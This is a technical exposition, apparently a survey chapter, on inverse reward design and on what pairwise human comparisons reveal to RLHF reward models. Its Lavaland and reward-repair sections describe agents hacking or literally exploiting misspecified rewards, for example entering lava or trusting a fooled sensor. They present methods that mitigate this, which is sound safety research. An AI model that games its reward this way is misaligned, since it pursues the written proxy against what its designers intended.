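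The same reasoning applies to any feature whose average is the same under every reward function the designer could write. For example, if the robot always reaches the target exactly once, a bonus of 100 for reaching it multiplies both exp(β w·φ̃) and Z̃(w) by e^(100β), so the factor cancels in their ratio.

Unlimited reward functions, each chosen independently, would reveal how much better one behaviour is than another in the training environment, because

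log( P(w̃₁) / P(w̃₂) ) = β × (difference in intended reward between the two resulting behaviours).

Potential shaping changes none of these differences, so it cannot be detected here either. In the earlier job and retirement example, a designer could have written either the original or the shaped rewards. Inverse reward design treats both as equally compatible with what the designer wrote, so a robot that uses it has reason to doubt the reward of 9 for resigning if the company starts to rehire everyone who leaves.

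### Planning for the worst case

The robot still has to decide whether to cross lava. If it maximises average reward over the posterior, it acts as if each weight equalled its average, and so ignores its uncertainty. Suppose the lava weight is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10, each step has a reward of −1, and the robot can take either a 4-step shortcut across one lava cell or an 8-step detour. The average lava weight is zero, so the shortcut is worth −4 and the detour −8, and the robot crosses the lava.

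Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use *risk-averse planning* instead. The robot draws a sample of weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and chooses the trajectory with the best worst case:

maximise over ξ: minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ).

If the sample includes a lava weight near −10, the worst case for the shortcut is about −14, and the robot takes the detour.

This uses the ambiguity without resolving it. The prior still determines how far the robot will go to avoid lava. The robot would cross the lava if the detour took 16 steps, but with a prior that extended down to −100, it would accept a detour of 100 steps. The number of samples also matters. With four samples from the original prior, there is a 24 percent chance that every lava weight is above −4 and the robot takes the shortcut. With twenty samples, this chance is below one in a thousand.

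Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several versions of the planner and found that taking the worst case separately at each step was considerably more robust than taking it once for the whole trajectory. They suspect this is because a single sampled set of weights then needs to assign low reward to only one type of terrain, not all of them at once.

The planner also needs a reference point. Shifting all the features by a constant doesn't change the posterior, but it can change which trajectory has the best worst case. For example, if we measure features relative to the detour, the detour is worth zero under all the sampled weights, and the robot takes the shortcut only if it is better than the detour under all of them. The version that worked best used the average features from the training environment as the reference point, which encourages the robot to behave similarly to how it would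 have there.

### The Lavaland experiments

To test the method, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues created Lavaland, a set of grid maps on which a robot moves in four directions towards a target. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. The experiments had four conditions:

| Condition | What the robot observes | Why a literal robot may enter lava |
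|---|---|---|
| Side effects | An indicator for each terrain, including lava | The written weight on lava is arbitrary |
| Reward hacking | Terrain indicators from two sensors, which always agree in training | Lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers for each cell, with no indicator for lava | A formula fitted to the other terrains gives lava an arbitrary reward |
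| Classifier features | A classifier's label for each cell: dirt, grass or target | The classifier may label lava as the target |

In the first two conditions, the researchers picked the written reward function at random. In the other two, the designer intended rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot that lava might exist. For the raw observations, the designer fitted a linear regression to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains.

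The two sensors always agree in training, just as quiet and space always occur together in the hotel example, so the data determine only the sum of the weights on their two "target" indicators. A reward function that relies entirely on one sensor is as plausible as one that relies entirely on the other. The worst-case planner therefore prefers a cell that both sensors classify as the target.

The researchers measured how often each robot entered lava, using a robot that maximised the written reward as the baseline. When the robot was given terrain indicators, inverse reward design reduced both side effects and reward hacking, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe its avoidance of lava in these simple problems as reliable. The results with raw observations were essentially the same, even though neither the designer nor the robot had a concept of lava. Lava produces unusual combinations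 of the 50 numbers, and many reward functions that assign the same rewards to dirt, grass and the target assign different rewards to these combinations.

The classifier condition was much harder for every method. Some lava cells looked like the target to the classifier, so the literal robot often went wrong. The inverse reward design robot also did worse, because it had to use a linear function of the raw observations to explain behaviour based on the classifier's labels, while also working out what was uncertain.

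These experiments don't measure what a robot loses by being cautious, because the only unfamiliar terrain was harmful and a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a risk-averse robot would also avoid something unfamiliar but good, such as a giant pot of gold. As in the first section's argument about two worlds with the same data, a robot that always takes the detour is right if the lava weight is −10 and wrong if it is 0. Always taking the detour is sensible if lava destroys robots and a detour adds four steps, but this judgement about the stakes doesn't come from the written reward function.

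### Asking the designer

The alternative is to gather more information. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a customer who designs a reward function for an assistant that buys flights. She would pay $5 extra to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the weights on price and stopovers until the assistant picks the best flight in the training environment, a $7 nonstop. The assistant never wrongly picks an overnight flight while she is adjusting the weights, so she forgets to penalise overnight flights, and the assistant later buys one because it is cheap.

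Their method asks her to choose between reward functions that do not lead to the best flight. For example, two reward functions might both put zero weight on stopovers, with one selecting a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. If she picks the second, the assistant learns that she dislikes overnight flights. Repeated questions like this can reveal how she ranks all the available behaviours, while a perfect designer's single choice from the full list reveals only which is best. With ten reward functions that lead to different behaviours, there are 10 possible best choices but more than 3.6 million rankings.

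The method selects the question with the highest expected information about the intended reward r*:

H[answer] − E( H[answer | r*] ).

H is the entropy, as before. The first term measures how uncertain the robot is about the answer, and the second subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the intended reward. That remaining uncertainty comes only from the designer's errors.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this on flight shopping, with 100 flights and 20 features, and on a navigation task with 20 objects in a grid. They measured *regret*, the shortfall in intended reward compared with the best possible behaviour, in new environments. After as few as five answers, even random questions with few options led to lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design. Actively chosen questions reduced regret considerably further. A single question with many options was more informative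 at first, because it quickly revealed the best behaviour in training, but questions with few options were better for learning about other behaviour.

This solves the problem of overnight flights but not that of lava. The training environment included overnight flights, although the best behaviour there gave no information about them. Lava was absent from training, and Mindermann and colleagues note that their method cannot infer the weight of an absent feature. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) therefore extends the questions to batches of new environments that the agent meets in use, and adds a risk-averse planner for use until the agent has learned the reward function.

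*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents another method, which starts from how the robot behaves under the written reward. People compare this behaviour with that of a reference policy, and the method then corrects the reward only for transitions that the designer wrongly gave a high value. A few such corrections may be enough, so people do not have to teach the robot a reward function from scratch.

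### Separate rewards for separate environments

Designers can also provide more information by writing a different reward function for each environment. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, call this *independent reward design*. Each reward function only has to work in its own environment, and the robot combines them by multiplying their likelihoods:

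P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M̃₁) × … × P(w̃ₙ | w, M̃ₙ).

Suppose one of these environments is the map with the lava shortcut, the lava weight is equally likely to be −10 or 0, and β is 1. If the designer writes a reward function that makes the robot take the 8-step detour, the probability that lava is harmful rises from 0.5 to 0.98. This choice does not show how harmful lava is, though, because a designer with a lava weight of −10 would choose the detour with probability 0.998, and one with a weight of −100 would choose it almost certainly.

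Ratner and colleagues compared writing a separate reward function for each environment with the usual practice of writing one for all environments. They asked 30 people to set weights for a robot on grid maps, and another 60 to do so for a simulated robot arm moving near a person and a vase. With separate reward functions, people took 51.4 percent less time on average and found the task easier, and regret in new environments was 69.8 percent lower.

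Some of this benefit could have come from treating the written rewards as evidence rather than from dividing up the task. To separate the two effects, Ratner and colleagues also applied inverse reward design to the single reward function. This improved the results on the grid maps, but separate reward functions still led to significantly lower regret in both studies.

The choice of environments affects what the robot can learn. In follow-up experiments, the researchers counted how many reward functions would produce the desired path on each map. When only a few did, people took longer to find one, but regret in new environments was lower because less ambiguity remained. Writing a separate reward function for each map had the clearest advantage over writing one for all maps when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two types, the trade-offs were easy with either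 method, and with all five, people had to consider every weight on every map anyway.

Participants in these studies could see the desired path on each map and only had to reproduce it, so the results do not show how well designers notice undesirable behaviour on their own.

### When the designer or the environment is different

The inference depends on the assumed value of β. In the example with two routes, the probability that the penalty for grass is 2 rose to 0.72 after a single reward function. With β equal to 10, it would have risen to 0.993. The robot will therefore become too confident if designers are less reliable than it assumes. Mindermann and colleagues note that β may need tuning for each application, but their simulated designer made errors at exactly the rate the method assumed.

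Designers may also repeat the same mistake. Suppose a designer writes a reward function for one map with these two routes and copies it to four similar maps without checking the result. If the robot treats all five uses as independent choices, it will assign a probability of 0.99 to the higher penalty for grass, even though the designer made only one choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not account for such systematic errors.

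A robot's mistake about the training environment can be worse. Suppose the designer worked on a map without lava and wrote a reward function that penalises steps and ignores lava, but the robot believes the training map was the one with the lava shortcut. On that map, this reward function would have led through the lava, so the robot takes the designer's oversight as approval. If it initially considered lava weights of −10 and 0 equally likely, it now assigns probability 0.997 to the weight of 0, which would make lava harmless. A LessWrong post, *introduction to choice set misspecification in reward*, describes experiments on the general problem, in which a robot is wrong about which options a person chose from.

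The robot must also be able to represent the intended reward. Weighted sums of features remain a common simplification, according to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), but they can't express every preference. When Mindermann and colleagues simulated a designer who cared about combinations of features, a robot that assumed a weighted sum became confident about the reward function but still performed badly in new environments. A robot that allowed for combinations learned them, even though it asked only about weighted sums.

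### How much information would be enough?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, analyse what happens when a very capable agent takes a written reward function literally. The agent knows its environment, and rewards depend only on outcomes. The researchers call the agent's performance catastrophic if its average intended reward falls below a threshold V†, which is no higher than what the best policy chosen without any information would achieve. To avoid this, the written reward r̂ must contain at least

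I(r*; r̂) ≥ D(V† ‖ v) / p

bits of information about the intended reward r*. Here p is the highest probability with which the agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the possible environments. The number v is slightly above the average intended reward from optimising a reward function unrelated to the designer's values. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin tosses that succeed with probabilities V† and v.

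A safe reward function can require a lot of information, mainly because most outcomes are impossible in any given environment. Identifying one good outcome is of little use if the agent can't bring it about, so the reward function has to identify roughly 1/p of them. If V† is 0.5, v is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is not prohibitive. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a coding agent, specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and the reward function might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Whether a safe reward function is feasible therefore depends heavily on how rare good outcomes are and how hard it is to foresee which will be possible.

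The theorem also assumes that the designer's choice of reward function reflects nothing about the actual environment beyond what the intended reward reveals. A designer who tests the reward function on maps like those the robot will face violates this assumption, and can focus on outcomes that are likely to be possible. The basic version also assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about others. An extension lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups.

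Inverse reward design can still have the problem. Its worst-case score, minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ), is also a fixed function of the trajectory, and interpreting a written reward more carefully cannot add information about the designer's values. In Lavaland, caution helps because the robot can usually find a path similar to those in training. If every outcome it can reach is unfamiliar, the worst-case score gives little basis for choosing among them.

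Marklund and colleagues prove that if the strength of the agent's optimisation is limited, even a reward function with very little information can lead to better results than the best uninformed policy, provided that some policies that seem equally good in advance actually differ. They do not give a general rule for setting the limit, and too strict a limit makes the agent less useful. They therefore suggest updating the reward function while the agent works, using the designer's feedback and answers to questions about uncertain outcomes, but leave open when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

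## What do pairwise comparisons reveal?

Designers often struggle to write a reward function, and few people can demonstrate the ideal answer to a difficult question. It is usually much easier to say which of two answers is better, so developers of language models show people a prompt with two answers and record which one they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which someone asked for the name of South Africa's president. One model named Jacob Zuma, who had already left office. The person preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source.

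Developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, which scores each answer, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Until the next section, we treat the choices as if one person had made them all.

### Fitting scores to choices

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, the first section's logistic choice rule. For a prompt x and answers y and y′, it assumes that

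P(y over y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Training adjusts the scores r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by maximizing the sum, over all choices, of log σ(score of the winner − score of the loser). A choice contributes −0.69 to the sum if the two scores are equal, −0.13 if the winner is ahead by 2, and −2.13 if it is behind by 2, so confident mistakes lower the sum the most.

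There are too many possible answers to list a score for each, so the reward model computes scores from features. A language model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers φ(x, y), 4,096 for LLaMA 7B, and the score is a weighted sum η·φ(x, y). The predicted probability that one answer beats another depends on their features only through the difference between them, so fitting the weights η is an ordinary logistic regression. In practice, developers also adjust the language model that produces the features.

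*Direct preference optimization* skips the separate reward model. It uses β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) as the score, where π is the policy in training and π₀ the policy before training, and maximises the same sum. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that with unlimited data the two methods lead to equally good policies if both models are flexible enough. If only the reward model is too simple, the direct method does at least as well; if only the policy is too simple, the method with a reward model does at least as well. With limited data, a reward model can have an advantage. In their example, where only k of d features matter, the direct method's error after n comparisons is at least of order d/n, while a reward model fitted to use few features can reduce the error to about k log(d)/n.

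### What stays open when the model is true

Even if people follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so the scores of answers to each prompt are known only up to a shared constant. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) shows that this constant also cancels in direct preference optimization and has no effect on the resulting policy. The ambiguity is therefore harmless when choosing among answers to the same prompt. But scores cannot be compared across prompts, so an answer about taxes with a score of 11 is not necessarily better than an answer about soup with a score of 3.

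The same thing can happen within a prompt. Suppose people compare two short answers, A and B, and two long answers, C and D, but never a short answer with a long one. We could then add any number to the scores of both long answers and still fit the comparisons equally well. If people prefer A to B and C to D, the best answer could be A or C, and more comparisons of the same kind would not show which. In general, if no chain of comparisons links two groups of options, each group's scores have their own unknown constant. Comparing one option from each group often enough reveals the difference between the constants.

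*Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) shows that shared features can also link answers that people never compared directly. Suppose an answer's score is w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × clarity. If A and B differ by one unit of accuracy, and C and D by one unit of clarity, the two comparisons reveal w₁ and w₂. If C is as accurate as A but two units clearer, its score must be 2w₂ higher. This inference works only if accuracy and clarity are all that matters. If the answers in each pair are equally long, for example, a dislike of long answers would cancel out of both comparisons, so these data could not reveal it.

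As with demonstrations, the data also don't determine the scale of the scores if we don't know how reliably people choose. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) extends this to several raters of unknown reliability who share one reward function. If their comparisons are suitably connected, the data determine the rewards up to a constant and a common scale. If a rater may deliberately pick the worse option, which counts as negative reliability, the data don't determine which options are better, because reversing all the rewards and the signs of all the reliabilities fits equally well.

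An unknown scale does not affect which option has the highest score, but an unknown form of noise can. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) considers three outcomes, where people prefer the first to the second with probability 0.7, the second to the third with probability 0.8, and the first to the third with probability 0.903. Under the logistic rule, rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386 fit these numbers. Under a different rule, in which the probability rises almost in a straight line and then flattens, rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3 fit them too. Now suppose someone can have the second outcome for certain or take a gamble with a 61 percent chance of the first and a 39 percent chance of the third. The gamble is worth −0.024 with the first set of rewards and +0.005 with the second, so the two rules recommend different actions. (The paper prints the two chances the other way round, but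 then both sets of rewards favour the certain outcome.)

We can therefore infer the strength of people's preferences from how often they choose each option only if we know how strength affects choice. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) proposes using other evidence, such as response times, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. The method ranks comparisons by speed only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those made by the same person, since some people are faster than others. In tests with simulated response times, it needed 61 to 83 percent as much data as the Bradley–Terry model to perform equally well.

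### What comparison data contain

Rather than assuming that scores exist, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data. Let P(x, y, y′) be the probability that a record contains prompt x, winner y and loser y′. The *conditional preference distribution* is

ω(y over y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)).

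If A wins 70 of every 100 recorded comparisons with B, ω(A over B) is 0.7, however rare those comparisons are. Unlimited data identify ω for every pair they include, whether or not the Bradley–Terry model is true.

Scores can reproduce ω exactly if and only if there is a positive number h(x, y) for each answer such that, for all pairs in the data,

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′).

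The left-hand side is the odds that y beats y′. Under the Bradley–Terry model these odds are e^(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), so h is e^r and r is log h.

This is a strong restriction on any loop of comparisons. In the example with three outcomes, the odds of the first against the second are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, and those of the second against the third are 0.8/0.2 = 4. For any scores to fit, the odds of the first against the third must be 2.33 × 4 = 9.33, a probability of 0.903. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, states the same condition as a requirement that the log odds add up to zero around every loop. If each prompt has only two answers, there are no loops, so some set of scores fits the data perfectly whatever people chose.

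Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way to collect data that guarantees a fit. If the winner and the loser for each prompt come independently from two distributions, p₊ and p₋, then scores of log(p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x)) reproduce ω. A developer might label every answer from a strong model as the winner and every answer from a weak one as the loser. An answer that the strong model gives 4 percent of the time and the weak one 1 percent of the time then scores log 4 = 1.39. The fit is perfect, but the score reflects how the developer built the data set, and nobody had to judge the answer. If the developer instead makes winners by editing losers, the two are not independent, and scores may not fit.

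### Fitting scores to a cycle

Developers can fit scores to any data, so it is important to know what they get when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the quantity minimised in training, the negative of the sum above averaged over the data, equals

C + Z × E[ D(ω ‖ P_r) ].

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and predicted probabilities for a pair. E averages over pairs, weighted by how often people compare them. C and Z do not depend on the scores. With unlimited data, training therefore finds the score model closest to ω on average.

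Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7, and the data contain all three pairs equally often. Each of these log odds is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, so they add up to 2.54 around the loop instead of zero. The best scores must predict the right overall share of wins for each option. Each option wins 70 percent of its comparisons with one rival and 30 percent with the other, or half in total. Equal scores predict exactly this, and apart from an added constant there is only one best fit. The fitted model therefore predicts 0.5 for every pair, and its divergence from the data is

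0.7 × log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.5) = 0.082 nats per comparison.

(A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms.) More data cannot reduce this number, but they make the failure easy to detect. After 1,000 comparisons, the data would typically be about e^82 times as probable under the real probabilities as under the fitted model. Unlike the traveller's weights on quiet and space, the cycle can be detected from the data, but the fitted scores describe someone indifferent between all three options.

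The fit also depends on how often the developer compares each pair. If A and B appear together twice as often as the other pairs, the best fit ranks A first, C second and B last. It predicts that A will beat C 54 percent of the time, although C wins 70 percent of their comparisons. By doubling the comparisons for a different pair, the developer could put B or C at the top.

Scores can even contradict a ranking on which all the majorities agree. In an example by Xing, A is better than B and B is better than C. People prefer A to B and A to C, each with probability 0.6, and B to C with probability 0.88. If all three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B comes first because it beats C so often. Xing explains that people may pay less attention to some differences than to others. For example, C might be much worse than A because of a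 subtle error. A nearly even split between them would then not show that they are nearly equal in value.

Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Removing ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. Even the best-fitting scores could not explain 4.2 percent of the log odds, measured by weighted squares. Chance alone would produce 2.5 percent on average and more than 3.5 percent only one time in twenty, so the cycles are probably real, though small. Allowing for chance, Xing estimates that scores lose about 0.0013 bits per comparison, roughly a ninetieth of the loss in the example with A, B and C. Limited attention may not be the cause of the cycles, because the votes also combine many people and prompts.

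Pukdee and colleagues tested their theorem on two artificial data sets with the same best scores. One followed the Bradley–Terry model, and they added cycles to the other. As they increased the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the scores fell from 0.24 to 0.10 without cycles, and from 0.25 to 0.07 with them. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points without cycles, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 with them. The scores were equally learnable in both data sets, but with cycles even the best scores would have given the wrong probabilities.

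### How many comparisons are enough?

When scores do fit, the amount of data needed depends on what Pukdee and colleagues call margin and connectivity. The *margin* of a pair is the gap between the true scores of its two answers. With a gap of 2, people choose the better answer 88 percent of the time, and the majority of three choices is right 96 percent of the time. With a gap of 0.2, people choose the better answer only 55 percent of the time, and it takes about 270 choices for the majority to be right 95 percent of the time.

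*Connectivity* measures how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in use. For two possible score functions f and g, let d be their difference, f − g. Connectivity is the smallest value, over all such pairs, of

E[ (d(x, y) − d(x, y′))² ] / Var(d),

where the numerator averages over the training comparisons and the denominator is the variance of d among the answers on which the developer wants to use the scores. If two functions agree on every training comparison but differ on those answers, connectivity is zero, and no amount of data can tell them apart. This is what happens with the short and long answers above, and with hotel rooms whose quiet and space always go together. Connectivity thus turns the yes-or-no question of identification into a matter of degree.

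Suppose a prompt has ten answers, each with its own score. If people compare all 45 pairs equally often, connectivity is 2.2. If they compare the first answer only with the second, the second only with the third, and so on, connectivity is 0.11. Every gap between scores is still identified, but to compare the first answer with the tenth, we have to add up nine estimated gaps, each with its own error.

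If the true scores belong to the class that the developer fits, the average squared error in the estimated gaps is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

(1/λ) × (1/c) × (R + M√(log(2/δ)/n)).

λ is the connectivity, R measures how flexible the class of score functions is, and c and M depend on the largest possible score. If scores can be large, c is tiny, because we learn little about the size of the gap between two scores from near-certain choices, like those of the traveller with a weight of 20 on quiet. The bound is about 20 times as large for the chain as for all 45 pairs, but it describes the worst case. When the ten scores are close together, standard large-sample theory implies that the chain needs only about 3.7 times as many comparisons to reach the same average squared error.

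Margin matters when the aim is to predict which answer is better. An error in the estimated gap can reverse a pair only if it is at least as large as the true gap. Pukdee and colleagues therefore show that for any k > 0, the share of pairs in the right order is at least

P(margin ≥ k) − D × K / (k²λ),

where K is the error bound without the factor 1/λ and D is a constant. If all the gaps were half as large, the error would have to be a quarter of its size to give the same guarantee.

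In simulations with 16 items, a neural network learned a ranking from few comparisons more accurately when the researchers spaced the scores evenly, which made the smallest gap between scores as large as possible. The researchers also varied which items served as losers. Connectivity was highest, at about 4, when they chose losers almost at random. It fell to 0.03 when losers nearly always had very low scores, and to 0.006 when losers nearly always had very high scores. Accuracy was poor whenever connectivity was very low, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy.

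For a more realistic test, they trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public data sets. They then measured how often the models ranked pairs of answers from one of these, UltraFeedback, in the same order as an existing reward model.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
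| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the first two data sets despite its smaller margins, which suggests that connectivity matters. But there are only four data sets, and they differ in other ways. For example, the people who compared answers for HH-RLHF may have had different preferences from those the existing reward model learned.

### Comparing stretches of behaviour

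People can also compare what a robot does over several steps. Most researchers assume that people add up the rewards in each stretch of behaviour and apply the logistic rule to the difference. Skalse and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, unlimited data identify the reward for every possible step if the learner knows how reliably people choose and people compare stretches of every length. For instance, comparing a single step with doing nothing reveals that step's reward. As with demonstrations, this depends on people's mistakes, because error-free choices would reveal only how people rank the stretches.

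Comparisons of complete runs reveal less. According to *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), they determine the total reward of every run up to an additive constant shared by all runs. This is enough to find the best policy, but not always enough to recover the reward function.

In practice, the two stretches being compared usually have the same length. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show that the best policy may then be impossible to identify. Suppose a van receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its destination. Adding 2 to every reward raises the total of any two-step stretch by 4, so all the choice probabilities stay the same. But the van now earns +1 for every step, so its best policy changes from arriving as soon as possible to never arriving.

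They suggest that people instead judge how far each stretch falls short of the best possible behaviour. The *regret* of a stretch is the sum, over its steps, of

V*(s) − Q*(s, a),

the value of acting as well as possible from state s minus the value of taking action a first. The probability of preferring one stretch to another is σ(regret of the other − regret of the first). Suppose the van is three steps from its destination. Two steps towards it have a total reward of −2 and a regret of 0. Two steps away from it also have a total of −2, but leave the van five steps from its destination instead of one, so their regret is 4. The summed-reward model predicts an even split, while the regret model predicts that people will prefer the first stretch 98 percent of the time.

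Knox and colleagues prove that regret comparisons identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. A stretch has zero regret if every action in it is optimal, and positive regret otherwise, so the stretches that no other stretch beats in a majority of comparisons reveal all the optimal actions. This holds whether or not people make mistakes, as long as they are more likely to choose the stretch with less regret and the data contain every pair of stretches of a given length infinitely often.

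Summed rewards fail this test when tasks can end early, as the van's can, and also when people never make mistakes. Suppose a gamble pays either 11 or −10 with equal probability, and a safe option pays 0. Someone who compares outcomes without error prefers winning to the safe option and the safe option to losing, whether the prize is 11 or 9. These comparisons therefore don't show whether the gamble is worth taking, which it is only if the prize is above 10. Summed rewards also fail if each stretch is a single step and the discount factor is unknown, because the discount factor then doesn't affect the person's choices.

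"Identify" has a weaker meaning here than elsewhere, because reward functions with the same best policies may still differ. Potential shaping changes V* and Q* by the same amount, so it never affects regret. In the job and retirement example, the original rewards give 0 for resigning and the shaped ones give 9, but both lead to the same regrets. Comparing summed rewards would distinguish them. With logistic choices, regret comparisons reveal the same things about a reward function as the Boltzmann-rational behaviour discussed earlier, and they leave the same problems if the environment changes.

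Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by asking participants recruited online to compare pairs of three-step drives by a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each step cost $1 or $2 depending on the road, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The participants learned these values, practised driving, and then judged 40 to 50 pairs each. After excluding those who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

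Each model's score is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choices people made, so lower is better. Tossing a coin scores 0.69, the summed-reward model scored 0.62, and the regret model scored 0.57. These scores correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.57 for the choices people made. The regret model is better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. Even among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the drive that ended in a more promising position.

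The researchers then used the preferences to learn reward functions. With about 180 or more preferences, both models led to nearly optimal driving, though the regret model usually did slightly better. With only 18 to 90, the regret model reached that level more often. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to improve the summed-reward model's performance. Without that batch, the summed-reward model did worse than driving at random.

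The participants knew what every outcome was worth, so the study shows how people judge behaviour when someone else gives them the goal. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is asked. Someone comparing a lottery winner with a person who sensibly did not buy a ticket might prefer the winner for the outcome or the other person for the decision.

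A learner that assumes the wrong model of how people compare options may mistake good decisions for valuable outcomes. Suppose people judge the van by regret but the learner thinks they are adding up rewards. It will conclude that, up to a constant, each step towards the destination is worth 0 and each step away is worth −2. This is a shaped version of the true reward, and it works as long as the destination stays where it is. If the destination moves to the other end of the road, a van following the learned reward will keep driving towards the old address, while one following the true reward of −1 per step will go to the new one.

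## What can the pooled choices of many people reveal?

Developers usually collect comparisons from many people and fit a single set of scores to the pooled data, as if one person had made every choice. When people disagree, even unlimited comparisons of this kind may not show which answer is best for them on average.

Suppose 70 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit of utility, and the other 30 percent prefer B by 4. Everyone follows the logistic rule, so a member of the majority chooses A with probability 0.731 and a member of the minority with probability 0.018. If a different, anonymous person makes each comparison, the pooled probability of choosing A is

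0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517.

Yet average utility favours B by 0.5, because 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5.

In another population, everyone prefers A by 0.069. The probability of choosing A is again 0.517, but here A has the higher average utility. Because the comparisons have the same distribution in both populations, the first section's two-world argument shows that any method of picking the answer with the higher average utility is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

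This problem arises because the logistic curve flattens as preferences grow stronger. If the minority preferred B by 40 instead of 4, average utility would favour B by 11.3, but the pooled probability of choosing A would fall only from 0.517 to 0.512.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that no deterministic method can always recover even the ranking of options by average utility from unlimited anonymous comparisons. The proof assumes that people choose without error, so a single vote contains no information about the strength of a preference. Mistakes help when all the choices come from one person, but they don't remove the problem when many people's choices are pooled. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves the same result for any continuous relation between utility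 differences and choice probabilities, as long as there are at least two answers and two types of people.

In a hypothetical example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to leave this information out, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but may seriously harm the students who need the money.

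Training ranks answers by average utility if people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under a mild further condition, it is enough for individual deviations from the average to be independent across answers and to have the same distribution for each. Advice about Pell Grants doesn't meet this requirement because people disagree about it much more than about most advice.

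### A hidden voting rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when all pairs of answers are equally common, training produces scores that rank answers by their *Borda count* rather than by average utility. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative, and it is equivalent to a well-known voting rule.

The best-fitting scores must predict each answer's actual overall share of wins, as in the previous section's example of a cycle. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating any given opponent, so it has a larger predicted share of wins. Ranking the answers by score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by their actual shares. Shirali and colleagues show that direct preference optimization leads to the same order.

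They illustrate the difference from average utility with three equally large groups of people who read summaries:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for people who want detail | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for people in a hurry | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for people with a mild taste for medium length | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Share of comparisons won | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

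Medium summaries have the highest Borda count but the lowest average utility. Although the fitted scores are almost equal, a model that always gives the highest-scoring answer will write only medium summaries.

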